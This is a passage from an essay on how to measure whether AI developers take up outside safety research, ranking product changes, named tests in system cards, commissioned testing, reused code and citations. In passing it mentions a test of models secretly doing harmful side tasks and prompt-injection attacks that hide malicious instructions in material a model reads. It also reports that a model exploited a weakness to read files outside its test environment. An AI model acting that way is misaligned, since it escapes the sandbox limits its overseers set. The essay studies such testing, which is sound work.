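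These are also hard to assign. Researchers at New York University led the bias benchmark, and CAIS and Scale AI created MASK, a test of honesty. SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can secretly do a harmful side task, has authors at Anthropic, so it is partly a self-citation. OSS-Fuzz and Firefox are software projects from Google and Mozilla, not safety papers, and it is debatable whether they belong in the count. Assigning the remaining three would require tracing their developers and those developers' affiliations.

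The choice of document matters even more for Google. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, Google publishes full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Anyone counting citations who collected one "card" from each developer would compare a summary from Google with complete documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Stronger signs of uptake

A documented product change is the best public evidence of uptake. Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI, Google and other affected services about their attack, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. This account comes from the paper itself, but ten of its authors worked at the two companies and were well placed to know. Most of the credit belongs to Google DeepMind's researchers, but the two authors in Zurich can point to a specific effect on commercial products. Little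 safety research produces evidence this clear, because most of it doesn't identify a flaw that a company can fix in a few weeks.

The next kind of evidence is a system card that names a test and reports the developer's results on it. This shows that the company used the research, whether or not it cites the paper. OpenAI and Anthropic both used ExploitGym, which is stronger evidence of its value than a citation from either would be. Such a test may still have no effect on the model or on the decision to release it. The count should also exclude general tests of ability such as MMLU, or the total will mostly reflect who writes popular tests of that kind.

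Commissioned testing can influence decisions more directly. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, but says input from external evaluators contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions. METR, based in Berkeley, tested the model's ability to speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's judgement that the risk was low. OpenAI worked with the American company Gray Swan, which tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

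A developer's use of an outside tester is weaker evidence of uptake than its use of a named test, because the developer may be paying for people's time and skill rather than using a particular research result. The credit can also be vague. In the summary of its card, Anthropic reports that an external tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness to read files outside its test environment, but calls the tester only "a partner".

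Reused code is even weaker public evidence of uptake, although the reuse can be certain. If a developer's published software includes a program from EPFL in Lausanne, the licence notice or list of components will usually record it. But developers keep most of their code private, and the code they publish often comes from research experiments that never affect a product. Counting reused code would also favour groups that write popular tools over groups whose ideas companies implement in their own code.

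An ordinary citation ranks last, unless the surrounding text explains what the developer did with the paper. Reading that text is manageable for system cards, which have few references. For thousands of research papers, a classifier could do the first sort. Valenzuela and colleagues built one that found 90% of the important citations in their sample, but about a third of the citations it selected were incidental, so someone would still have to read its selections.
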